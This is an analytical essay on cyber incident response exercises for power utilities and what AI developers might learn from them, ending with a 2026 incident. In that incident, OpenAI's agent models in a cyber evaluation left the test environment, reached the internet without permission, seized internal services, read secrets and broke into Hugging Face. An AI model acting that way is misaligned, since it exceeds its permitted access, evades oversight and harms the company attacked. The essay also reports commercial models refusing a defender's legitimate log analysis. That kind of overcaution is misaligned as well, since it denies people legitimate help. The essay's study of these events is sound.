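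Culler is less definite about how much warning to give. Players could be told nothing in advance, the theme of each day's attacks, or exactly what to look for and when. Telling them nothing is the most realistic option, but a beginner might spend the whole day without noticing an attack. She doubts that one approach can suit everybody, and recommends keeping the exercise realistic and explaining the attacks thoroughly afterwards.

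### Preserve the evidence or restore the power?

One of Culler's slides quotes a complaint to the red team: "We know you bricked this device, but we don't know how." Bricking a device makes it unusable. Culler doesn't regard getting stuck like this as a loss if the players consider what they would do next in a real substation.

They would have to choose between replacing the device at once and finding out what had happened to it. EPRI concluded from its tabletop exercises that investigating an incident would always conflict with returning to normal operations. Switching a device off erases its working memory, and disconnecting it from the network ends the record of its traffic. Most engineers would restart a dead relay, which may destroy the only evidence of an attack.

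The evidence matters to operators as well as investigators. In one of EPRI's scenarios, a firmware update contains malicious code that bricks a substation device. A month later, a second device of the same model fails in the same way after servicing. A utility that had replaced the first device without examining it would have restored service quickly but left itself open to the second failure. Alice Lippert, a former Energy Department adviser, told Sobczak in 2018 that a utility rebuilding an infected system can't be sure that no other threat remains in it.

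EPRI recommends that utilities settle much of this before an incident. For each type of device, a utility should work out which data an investigator would need, how to collect them, and which troubleshooting steps would destroy them. It can then save the evidence quickly and start the repair.

Practice won't remove the conflict entirely. The three utilities relied on manufacturers for detailed investigations because their own staff did not know how to do things like retrieve a device's firmware. DARPA reported in 2021 that grid devices did not yet have built-in support for forensic work, and that the research institute SRI International was designing a port to give investigators access to the data. Until devices have something like it, even a well-rehearsed team may be unable to explain what the red team did.

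### Few places, a long way away

Six utilities took part in the 2023 exercise. By 2025 the exercise had more than 250 participants from over 20 organisations, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering Resilience* (2025). The players formed three mixed teams and faced six scenarios, with attackers ranging from noisy amateurs to a stealthy group trying to cause a particular physical effect. Separate hunt teams practised adapting their search methods to OT. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII, held the same autumn.

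To reach smaller utilities, the department planned a training week for public power utilities and co-operatives from 29 September to 2 October 2026. NRECA advertised it as the first "co-op week". Shortly before registration closed, about ten places remained for public power, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). The week adds dozens of places, but thousands of organisations own or run parts of the US grid.

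Travel is another obstacle. The Guam team traveled about 9,600 miles in 2025. Even for a utility in New York, the trip takes security staff and operators away from their jobs for most of a week, and a small utility may not have anyone to cover for them. No good public figure exists for the cost of each exercise. RADICS cost $118 million over five years, but that also paid for developing the tools.

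Participants also have to remember what they learned. When RADICS ended, Lynn worried that the participating utility workers' skills would go stale. An annual exercise helps only if the same people return or teach their colleagues, and a real attack may well begin when none of them is working.

Regional exercises could let defenders practice against a live attacker closer to where they work. The U.S. Army's *Connecticut National Guard hosts Cyber Yankee 2026* (2026) describes a two-week event in New England where, after a week of classes, National Guard units and private utilities work together against a red team. Cyber Shield, a National Guard exercise, focused on the power sector in 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes a North Carolina officer who moves his experts to the red team in that exercise so that newer staff can learn to defend.

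The published case for Liberty Eclipse is mostly praise from its organisers and attendees. They can describe what surprised them, but are less able to judge whether they would now contain an attack sooner. For a utility that has never checked its emergency contacts or agreed who can disconnect a substation, a tabletop exercise is probably the better first step. Liberty Eclipse is more useful to a utility that has done both but doesn't know whether its SOC would notice an intruder.

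### An isolated cluster with decoy weights

Judging by the grid exercises, the nearest equivalent at an AI developer would be an isolated copy of part of the computing cluster that it uses to train or serve models. The developer would fill the copy with decoy weights, files with the size and format of a real model but no value to a thief. A red team, given an engineer's account by white card, would try to copy the decoys to a server standing in for the outside world. The SOC would use its normal tools, while the engineers who run the cluster would keep running training jobs or answering customer requests, much as the utility's operators keep power flowing.

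The gap between the SOC and the operators would probably appear at an AI developer too. An analyst might see several terabytes leaving a storage system, but only the engineers would know whether it was a scheduled backup. The conflict over evidence would also arise, since engineers would want to wipe and restart a compromised machine while investigators would want the contents of its memory.

A developer has an advantage over a utility because it needs no island and could repeat the exercise whenever it had spare machines. But real clusters move huge amounts of data all day, so theft from a quiet copy of one would be too easy to spot unless the organisers generated convincing background traffic. The organisers would also have to depart from Culler's advice about early blocking. A utility can learn a lot by letting the red team continue, but an AI developer's staff most need practice at stopping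 the transfer before it finishes.

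## Does practice make responders faster? What has been measured

An AI developer's staff have to act quickly to stop a theft before the transfer finishes, so it matters whether practice makes responders faster. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on utility staff. A brief search of the web, a preprint server and the medical research database PubMed found no study that timed them before and after a practice-based exercise, with or without a comparison group. A longer search might find one, and utilities or national laboratories may have unreleased timings.

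The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from surveys, self-assessments, a computer simulation, experiments with students and accounts of real emergencies. Some of it is decent evidence that exercises do something useful, but very little of it concerns speed.

### What utility staff think of their exercises

The closest study of utility staff, Garmon's *A Study of Perceptions on Incident Response Exercises, Information Sharing, Situational Awareness* (2019), surveyed the opinions of 229 people who work on the power grid. It examined how their views of exercises, information sharing and situational awareness (knowing what is happening on one's own systems) affect planning for incidents. Garmon concluded that the industry's efforts in these areas had advanced its planning for an attack.

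Garmon used partial least squares structural equation modelling. The method combines the answers to several questions into a score for each underlying attitude, then estimates how well some scores predict others, along paths the researcher specified in advance. It can show that people who think well of their exercises also think well of their plans, but not easily that the exercises improved the plans. A utility with a generous security budget probably has better exercises and better plans, and its staff would rate both highly even if neither had influenced the other.

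Better planning also may not speed up the response. A utility could rewrite its plan after an exercise and still take just as long to find an intruder.

Research on exercises in Norwegian power companies focuses on how response teams coordinate, make decisions and share knowledge. The tabletop research that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed has a similar focus. It makes sense to study these things in a discussion, where an observer can notice, for example, that the only person who understands the control system wasn't invited. But participants in a discussion don't detect or contain an actual attack, so researchers can't time how fast they do it.

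### What the large exercises record

NERC doesn't collect timings from GridEx, even though hundreds of organisations face the same core scenario. In GridEx V, players dealt with a version of CrashOverride, the malware that cut power to part of Kyiv in 2016. When NERC published its report on the exercise, Matt Duncan, a manager at E-ISAC, told E&E News that it had no record of how well each utility had coped and that the utilities grade themselves.

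Only 148 of the 526 organisations that took part in GridEx V (28%) submitted self-evaluations, and 82 of 252 (33%) answered the survey after GridEx VII. E-ISAC could not observe play directly because staff took part from their own workplaces across the continent, so it had to rely on what they chose to report.

So few organisations answered the GridEx VII survey that even very favourable answers would leave much uncertainty about how many the exercise helped. Suppose, as an invented example, that 74 of the 82 respondents (about 90%) had said it improved their response. The true share would be 29% if every organisation that didn't reply disagreed, and 97% if they all agreed. It would probably lie well inside that range, but the survey results alone wouldn't be enough to locate it. Organisations for which the two-day exercise went badly may have been too embarrassed to reply, or especially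 keen to complain.

There is a good reason for not grading: no-fault play is probably the price of getting so many utilities to take part at all.

Grades would also be hard to compare over time. "We do make each GridEx tougher than the last," Duncan told E&E News. A utility that took three hours to isolate a substation in two consecutive rounds might still have improved, if the second attack was harder.

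Duncan thought the exercises had changed behaviour. In the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, he credited GridEx with teaching utilities to speak with one voice in an emergency and introducing their executives to senior officials. He called it the only way the industry had built that culture. He was well placed to notice such a change, but he worked for the organisation that runs GridEx, and the many hurricanes utilities had been through together in the same years could also explain it.

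Response times are also missing from the contents that the American Public Power Association lists for NERC's report on GridEx VIII.

Liberty Eclipse could produce timings much more easily, because the red team knows when it logged in and when it sent each command. The organisers would only need to compare those times with the SOC's log. Culler's slides on the exercise contain no response times, though they mention data collection and self-evaluations by the National Guard units. She suggests measuring the share of attacks that players detect. That would at least record performance, but not how long a team took to notice an attack.

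Researchers have measured grid operators more closely, but on a much smaller scale. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* describes one session in which two operators worked normally in a simulated control room for five minutes. The trainers then began a cyberattack that fed them false data from a power company's stations. The operators had to notice the problem, contact the company and trace the source. The researchers recorded both operators' heart rates and tracked one operator's eye movements to see which screens held that person's attention.

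The session's purpose was to design better control rooms, and two people are too few for any claim about training. But it had the trained operators, known attack start and defined task that a timing study needs. Recording when each operator first noticed the false data would have added almost nothing to the cost.

### The 44% that came from a simulation

*A socio-technical framework for cyber-resilience in hybrid oil-renewable energy grids* (Anderson and Hossain, 2026) reports a 44% reduction in the time from detecting an attack to isolating it, from 86.79 minutes to 48.42. Readers could easily mistake this for the missing evidence that training makes a utility's staff faster.

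The figures come from a discrete-event simulation, in which no staff took part. This computer model steps through the detection, decision, isolation and recovery stages of an incident, drawing a duration for each at random from a range the researchers set. Anderson and Hossain ran it for two invented attacks, one on the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid and the other on electric vehicle chargers. They simulated each attack under ordinary conditions and again with a package of improvements, and suggest around a thousand trials per condition.

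The package consists of tighter network segmentation, automatic isolation of parts of the grid, dashboards and playbooks shared by security staff and operators, and faster exchange of threat intelligence. It does not include exercises. Anderson and Hossain recommend frequent red-team simulations elsewhere in the paper, but the 44% figure does not measure the effect of those simulations.

The larger difficulty is that the model's assumptions mostly determine its result. In an invented case, deciding what to do takes 30 to 70 minutes, with an average of 50, and isolating the equipment takes 20 to 40, with an average of 30, so the whole response averages 80 minutes. If we assume that a shared dashboard halves the decision time, the average falls to 25 + 30 = 55 minutes, a cut of 31%. A thousand trials will give roughly 31%, and a million will give it more exactly, but the assumption that a dashboard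 halves decision time can only be tested with real operators.

The paper's other gains are not independent support. Recovery time fell by 37.6% in the inverter attack, and the energy customers went without fell by 37.8%, from 11.64 to 7.24 megawatt-hours. The model calculates this energy by multiplying the affected load by the length of the disruption, and it draws the load from the same range in both conditions. The energy saving therefore follows almost automatically from the researchers' assumption of shorter delays.

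Anderson and Hossain define detection-to-isolation time in two ways, so it is unclear when the measurement starts. In one passage, it is the time needed to decide on containment and carry it out. In another, it also includes the time sensors take to notice the anomaly. If an attack went unnoticed for weeks and then took 48 minutes to isolate, the result would be 48 minutes under the first definition and weeks under the second.

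The simulation still has some value. Anderson and Hossain say they based the ranges on past incidents and sector guidance, and they are right that nobody can attack a working grid to see what happens. A model like theirs can help a utility decide which delay to reduce. For instance, if most of the response time goes to making decisions, buying a faster way to isolate equipment will save little time.

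A study of real delays by McEvoy and Kowalski linked missed alarms at three European utilities to unclear roles and cluttered screens. The median delay was 22 minutes. Practice could plausibly help with unclear roles, since people who rehearse together find out who is supposed to act. It would do less about cluttered screens, which need to be redesigned.

### Students, port workers and the Manchester Arena

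There is more research outside the power industry, some of it better designed. The best-designed study is a randomised trial by Glas and colleagues with 144 students. Random assignment spreads talent, experience and enthusiasm evenly between the groups, apart from chance, so any later difference can be attributed to the training. Glas and colleagues found a shorter training time with equal knowledge at the end.

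The shorter learning time is a gain for a university or a company paying for its staff's time. But the trial measured how long people needed to learn the material, not how fast they responded to an intruder, and two employees who learn at different speeds may respond equally fast. The participants were also students, who were not tired from a night shift or working alongside control-room colleagues who wanted the power kept on.

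*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) examines which features of a team's behaviour predict success in a tabletop exercise. The teams play the incident response staff of a medium-sized or large organisation and have about 90 minutes to deal with several incidents at once, such as a data breach, while communicating with others. They use a browser-based platform that supplies the information they need and reduces instructors' paperwork.

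This question is useful to an instructor, who might spot a struggling team early and step in, but answering it doesn't show whether the exercise improves the team. The strongest team may have arrived with the most knowledge and gained nothing from the exercise. Measuring any gain would require testing the team again later, preferably on a problem that doesn't resemble the first. Similarly, the milestone logs that Vykopal and colleagues collected can show which team was quicker, but not whether the exercise made it quicker.

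Biege and colleagues' review cites work that compares experts with novices in incident response teams. Such comparisons can show what skilled responders do differently. But experts have usually spent years on real incidents as well as in exercises, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from each.

Emergency planners outside cybersecurity sometimes assess participants before and after an exercise. *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments* describes exercises for an outbreak of infectious disease at a port. Participants rated their own competence and awareness before and after the exercise, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Average ratings rose from neutral to agreement. In the full-scale field exercise, which had 17 participants, ratings improved in five of the six areas, by 18.2% to 63.0%.

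These percentages are less exact than they look, because they depend on how the answers are numbered. A move from neutral to agreement is a 33% rise on a scale from 1 to 5 (from 3 to 4), but a 50% rise on a scale from 0 to 4 (from 2 to 3). With 17 people, two or three changed answers could also shift an average noticeably. And people who have just spent a day on an exercise have good reason to feel more competent. They may be right, but we can't tell from their ratings whether they became more skilled or only more confident.

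The researchers also noticed that the lowest ratings before the exercise were higher in the later field exercise than in the first command exercise. They suggest that repeated exercises had made people better prepared. This is possible, but the two kinds of exercise may also have attracted people with different jobs and levels of confidence.

The most persuasive accounts of a benefit come from a real emergency, the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* examines how exercises affected the response to it. Responders had previously taken part in two mass-casualty exercises, Elsa and Socrates. They most often credited Socrates, the practice-based one, which had given many of them experience they had lacked and a better understanding of their own roles and of how the whole system would respond.

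Responders mentioned the chance to practise in 11 interviews, knowing what to do in 10 and having a predetermined plan in eight. In seven, they talked about changing the response as events unfolded, which counts against a common worry that people who have done exercises will follow the script when the real emergency is different. In only four interviews did they mention lessons that organisations had acted on after an exercise.

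These interviews are better evidence than the port ratings because responders were looking back on what they had done in a real emergency. They could point to a role they had understood on the night because they had performed it before. But an interview can't show how long the same people would have taken if they had never rehearsed. Memory is also unreliable here, because someone who took part in a large exercise and then in a large emergency will naturally connect the two, even where ordinary professional experience explains most of how they performed.

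Cyberattacks are also harder to recognize than bombings, which weakens the analogy. Everyone at the Manchester Arena knew that an emergency had begun, but staff in a security operations center may spend most of an attack working out whether one is happening. Rehearsing roles is unlikely to help them much until they know.

### Sixteen minutes in Denmark

Real cyberattacks on utilities rarely leave a public record with times, but the May 2023 attacks on Danish energy companies did. SektorCERT, a non-profit supported by Danish infrastructure companies, runs sensors on its members' networks and alerts them to attacks. It found that attackers broke into 22 companies within a few days, according to Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical infrastructure*.

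The attackers used flaws in firewalls made by Zyxel. In the first wave, on 11 May by SektorCERT's own dating, they attacked 16 companies at once and took control of the firewalls at 11. Culler, who used the incident to introduce her talk on Liberty Eclipse, gives detailed times for the second wave:

| Time in May 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May, 14:44 | SektorCERT's alarm goes off as Member A's firewall downloads new software over an insecure connection |
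| 22 May, 15:00 | Member A isolates itself, then resets and updates the firewall |
| 22 May, 18:13 | Attackers hit Member B, which isolates itself less than two hours later |
| 24 May, 15:59 | Attackers compromise Member H, which did not know it had these firewalls |
| 25 May, 01:22 | Attackers compromise Member I |
| 25 May, 08:22 | Attackers hit Members J and K; K decides not to update its firewall, and attackers return over the following days |
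| 25 May, 11:45 | Member I loses remote contact with three sites and sends out crews to run them by hand |

Member A isolated itself 16 minutes after SektorCERT's alarm. That is fast, and it is a proper response time because both events have a recorded time. It excludes any time the attackers spent in the firewall before the alarm. It also depended on an outside organisation that was watching the traffic and could reach the right person at Member A within minutes.

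It is unclear whether practice explains such a fast response. Neither Culler nor Industrial Cyber reports which of these companies had taken part in exercises, so there is no way to compare those that had with those that hadn't. Even if Member A held a drill every month, one fast company would be weak evidence that practice speeds up response.

The companies had also just been through a real attack, which taught them more than an exercise could. On 1 May SektorCERT had sent its members an extraordinary warning to update their Zyxel firewalls. The first wave of attacks came ten days later, and SektorCERT's staff worked through the afternoon, evening and night with suppliers and members to secure all 11 compromised companies. When the same make of firewall was attacked again on 22 May, some of the speed of the response that afternoon may have come from this experience, but it could just as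 well have come from good software or an engineer who happened to be at his desk.

The slower responses seem to have had causes mostly unrelated to how well people had rehearsed. Member B was attacked in the early evening, and Culler calls the late hours an unusual factor. Member H had no record of its own equipment. Member K knew about the flaw and chose not to fix it. An exercise might have exposed the gap in Member H's records beforehand, but an inventory would have done so at much lower cost.

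It is also disputed how much the fast response achieved. SektorCERT believes that only a quick reaction stopped the attackers before they could use their access to damage infrastructure. Forescout, a security company that compared the attacks with its own data, found evidence that the two waves were unrelated and that the second was part of a mass campaign against firewalls that owners hadn't updated. Attackers had added Member A's firewall to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, and were using it against targets in the United States and Hong Kong. If Forescout is right, the people behind the second wave may have had no interest in Danish electricity, and a two-hour response might have protected customers as well as a 16-minute one.

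### Why a faster time might not mean a better team

Suppose a utility did time its staff, and after a week of practice they isolated an attacker in 40 minutes instead of 60. Several things other than improved skill could explain the difference.

The simplest explanation for a faster second response is that the analysts had seen the attack before. If the red team uses the same stolen account and the same relay, the analysts will remember where to look. Organisers can avoid this by changing the attack, but then they have to show that the second attack is as hard as the first. Otherwise, analysts could be faster only because the second attack was easier, or a harder attack could hide a real improvement.

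Players who expect a red team are more alert than usual. If they are equally alert in both tests, comparing the two may still be fair. But their times would be shorter than in a real attack, so a utility shouldn't use them to promise its regulator that it can contain a real intruder in 40 minutes. Culler says of the Danish attacks that it is hard to be prepared even when you know something is coming, so forewarning has limits, but it still removes much of the uncertainty that slows a SOC down.

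Comparing utilities that exercise with utilities that don't has a different flaw, because utilities choose whether to take part. A utility that can spare ten people for two days probably also has a well-staffed SOC and modern monitoring tools. Duncan acknowledged to E&E News that smaller utilities generally lack the expertise and resources of large ones, and called this "a gap we need to be honest about". If frequent participants responded faster, money might explain most of the difference.

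Then there is regression to the mean. A team's time on any one day depends partly on luck, such as who is on shift and which alert they open first. Managers are most likely to order extra training after a bad result, when luck was probably against the team, and the next result will tend to be better whether or not the training worked. Statisticians estimate the effect like this:

expected second time = average time + r × (first time − average time)

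Here r is the correlation between teams' times on two occasions, from 0 (all luck) to 1 (no luck). This example assumes that teams average 60 minutes on both occasions and that their times vary about equally on each. If r is 0.5, a team that first takes 90 minutes has an expected second time of 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 75 minutes. It would appear to have improved by 15 minutes without any training. A comparison group of equally slow, untrained teams would reveal this, because they would appear to improve too.

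The last problem is that a team can become faster by thinking less, and even a perfectly designed comparison would not remove it. In May 2021, ransomware infected the office IT of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, although the attackers had not directly compromised the systems that run it. Fuel shortages and panic buying followed in several states. Anderson and Hossain attribute the shutdown partly to slow internal communication and a lack of trained response staff, and describe it as overcompensation.

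That shutdown might have counted as a success if measured only by the time from first alert to isolation. The company may have had few better choices with the information it had, but its customers suffered more from the precaution than from anything the attackers did to the pipeline. Responders can also lose time by suspecting an attack where there is none. On Plum Island in 2018, the defenders spent a day investigating an ordinary grid anomaly, and a team that practised only on genuine attacks might learn to treat every anomaly as an attack.

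Response time therefore needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy, such as the share of alerts a team judges correctly or the amount of load it disconnects unnecessarily. A team that cuts its response time from 60 minutes to 40 but makes twice as many wrong disconnections has arguably become worse. Accuracy may matter more than speed to a utility, because its customers notice every wrong disconnection.

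### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

The evidence below is listed roughly from the strongest support for a claim to the weakest. The claims differ, so a good study of one can be useless for judging another.

| Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|
| The randomised trial by Glas and colleagues | Students can reach the same knowledge in less training time |
| Interviews after the Manchester Arena bombing | Responders believed that practice had helped them know their roles in a real emergency |
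| The Danish timeline | A company can isolate itself 16 minutes after an outside alarm |
| Ratings in *Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments* and Garmon's survey | People who exercise feel better prepared, or think better of their plans |
| GridEx self-evaluations | A minority of participants had these opinions of their own performance |
| Anderson and Hossain's simulation | If certain delays shrink by assumed amounts, the total shrinks accordingly |

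The evidence here isn't enough to estimate how much faster an exercise makes a utility's responders, and an AI developer that quoted a figure would be guessing. Practice probably speeds them up at least a little, because many of the delays found in exercises have mundane causes, such as an outdated phone number. A utility that corrects these faults should lose less time to them in a real attack.

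But that gain comes from correcting the fault, which a tabletop exercise may find just as well as a full-scale one. The case for spending more on an exercise with a live attacker depends on whether practice also helps analysts recognise an intrusion sooner and contain it correctly. The evidence on utility staff is weakest for this effect.

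## What AI developers have rehearsed, and what a real incident tested

Utilities have held joint exercises since 2011, but there is still little evidence of how much the practice speeds up their response. AI developers have a shorter public record, mainly two government tabletop exercises and a few sentences in safety policies. In July 2026, a real incident tested the responders at two AI companies, and both companies published accounts of what they did.

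### CISA's two tabletops

On 13 June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and civilian agencies defend their networks, held the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and Scale AI took part, along with security companies, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department. CISA didn't name Anthropic or Google, but either could have been among the "other leading technology firms" at the end of its list.

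The format resembled that of the first Liberty Eclipse, the 2016 discussion in Newport. Participants worked on how they would share information and coordinate, but did not have to find an intruder. CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, which is standard for tabletops, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the scenario explored "threats we are seeing now".

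CISA's working definition of an AI incident, quoted in SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, required the incident to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems it enables or creates, or of information stored on them. It also had to be serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and require someone to intervene.

Read literally, the requirement for disruption excludes weight theft and much serious misuse, because the model may keep working normally in both cases. CISA may not have meant it that strictly. But a developer that based its scenarios on this definition would rehearse for sabotage and outages, which utilities already know well, and could leave out theft and misuse.

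Scale AI hosted the second exercise, in which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI tested a draft of CISA's AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. The playbook sets out how companies and government should work together during an AI incident. Testing the draft before release was sensible because participants could still change it. CISA released the playbook in January 2025 and promised regular updates.

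The public record of the exercises has hardly grown since. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, CISA's web page for the programme, lists two exercises and still describes the playbook as work to come. It includes the scenario from the first exercise but not the second, and no after-action report for either. The page may be out of date, and CISA may have continued the work privately. Either way, a developer that didn't take part can read CISA's advice but can't learn where the participants had trouble.

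### What developers have promised

A public promise to hold exercises doesn't show that a company has held any, and a company may hold them without disclosing it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the clearest promise. In the May 2025 version of its safety policy, it committed to preparing procedures for pausing training, for a security incident involving model weights, and for severe jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). It added, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a compilation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes the passage.

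Unlike CISA's definition, the pledge covers both weight theft and misuse. But it doesn't specify how often Anthropic will hold exercises, whether outsiders will take part or whether anyone will publish the results, and an hour's discussion once a year would arguably satisfy it.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The introduction to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. That description is too general to show whether the pledge still applies, so it is safest to treat the pledge as a promise made in 2025. The new version also includes a goal for Anthropic's internal red-teamers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. Meeting that goal would strengthen the safeguards, but it wouldn't give anyone practice at responding when they fail.

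OpenAI has publicly confirmed taking part in an exercise but has not made a comparable promise. Matt Knight, then its head of security, said in CISA's announcement that OpenAI was proud to have taken part in the 2024 tabletop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Staff assess an incident's severity, notify the right teams, investigate and contain it. Afterwards they "may" hold a retrospective "if needed", whereas FEMA expects a review after every exercise. The framework's section on incidents doesn't mention rehearsing either plan.

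| Developer | Public statement | Scenario | Frequency | Outside participants | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Promise to run exercises | Training pause, weight-security incident, severe jailbreak | Not stated | Not stated | None promised in the pledge |
| OpenAI, CISA announcement | Report that it took part in a tabletop | Cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system | One exercise | Government agencies and other companies | CISA's scenario and playbook |
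| OpenAI, governance framework | Response plans, with no exercise in the incident section | None | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, as excerpted by METR | May share information with authorities about a dangerous model | None | None | None | None |
| xAI, as excerpted by METR | May close accounts, shut a system down and hold a post-mortem | None | None | None | None |
| G42, as excerpted by METR | Will write a response plan for breaches of its own framework | None | None | None | None |

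"None" in this table means only that the statement contains no such detail. METR chose passages to illustrate common features of the policies, so a developer may describe its exercises elsewhere. It may also run exercises frequently without disclosing them, because a published list of weaknesses would help an attacker. Security teams at large technology companies probably rehearse ordinary breaches routinely. But outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether a developer has practised for the theft of its weights, or how well its staff did.

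### Two companies, one intruder

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. During the test, the models, working as agents that act without step-by-step instructions, left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Although the incident involved neither stolen weights nor a customer misusing a model, it required the same work as those would: noticing an intrusion, deciding whether to stop valuable work, and telling another company.

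The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response don't learn what this means |
| 27 June | An alert reports scanning inside OpenAI's research network | On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
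| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | They take it offline, revoke credentials and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face, having detected the intrusion that week, discloses it publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI learns of the disclosure | It contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
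| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity on the rebuilt service | OpenAI starts stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The companies compare evidence and connect the two incidents |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement |

On 17 July OpenAI asked the victim, Hugging Face, whether OpenAI's data was safe, unaware that its own models had carried out the attack. The two companies made the connection three days later. By then Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

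In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two teams made contact. Both claims are consistent with the later report, but the statement left out the earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, describes the May observation and explains why it mattered. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

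These are the companies' own accounts, and both had reputations to protect. Even so, OpenAI's report gives more exact response times than anything NERC has published about GridEx. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal store and gained control of a research cluster. At 16:48 they created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

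The response on 5 July was fast but incomplete. Responders had a rebuilt service running within five and a half hours of opening the incident, but less than 47 hours after that, agents got back on the internet through a flaw the repair hadn't covered.

### The models that wouldn't help

Hugging Face gives no exact time for its first alert, so its response time is unknown. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through security data, and these helped it notice the intrusion. Its staff closed the flaws the attacker had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. They also called in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

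Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attacker had done. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own machines. By its own estimate, the company finished in hours what would normally take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

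Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose a capable model they can run themselves, and check it before an incident. It stresses that it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for vetted cybersecurity users. If Hugging Face had already been in such a programme, it might have avoided the refusals, at least from that provider.

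### What a discussion would have exposed

A tabletop could probably have exposed the failure in May. A facilitator would only have had to ask what a researcher should do on finding agents exchanging messages they weren't supposed to. If the researchers said they would note it, and the security staff said they would want to know at once, the gap would have been obvious within minutes. A tabletop limited to security staff would have missed it, because the people who saw the warning signs would have been absent.

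A tabletop could also have shown that nobody had clear authority to stop an evaluation or approve restarting it. OpenAI's changes since the incident suggest this was a real weakness. The company is defining which model behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected companies and restore service. But the published list of changes has no deadlines and doesn't include an exercise to test the new rules.

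The conversation on 17 July is an argument for joint tabletop exercises like CISA's. Two companies each held part of the evidence, but their first contact was about something else. If they had rehearsed together, someone at OpenAI might have thought to ask for the technical traces of the attack and check OpenAI's own systems for them. OpenAI had taken part in the 2024 exercise, but that lasted four hours, took place two years earlier and probably involved different people, so it would be unfair to conclude that the exercise failed.

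All of this is easier to see in hindsight. Exercise planners, including GridEx's organisers, can't write an inject for something they haven't thought of. None of the three scenarios in Anthropic's pledge involves a developer's own model attacking another company, and OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

### What only practice would have exposed

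The decision on 27 June is much harder to reproduce in a tabletop exercise. OpenAI was running an evaluation in which models were supposed to attack things, so there was an obvious innocent explanation for the alert. A facilitator who read the alert aloud would have spoiled the test by drawing attention to it. The Plum Island defenders had mistaken an ordinary fault for an attack. OpenAI's on-call staff made the opposite mistake and took a real warning for ordinary test activity. To learn how often staff dismiss real warnings this way, a developer would have to hide a red team's activity among genuine evaluations and see which alerts staff pursued.

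A tabletop exercise would probably also have ended when the service was rebuilt on 5 July, because participants tend to assume that their repair works. A red team that stayed and tried to get back in, as DARPA's did during the restarts on Plum Island, could have shown that the repair hadn't worked. OpenAI's responders had preserved the old service's storage before rebuilding, as EPRI advises utilities to do, but this evidence didn't help them until someone understood the messages in it.

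Timing may have mattered too. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, the last just after five on a Sunday morning at its San Francisco headquarters. The agents also did most of their damage to Hugging Face over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Neither company has shown that staffing caused a delay, but an unannounced drill on a Sunday could test for one in a way that an exercise on a Thursday afternoon could not.

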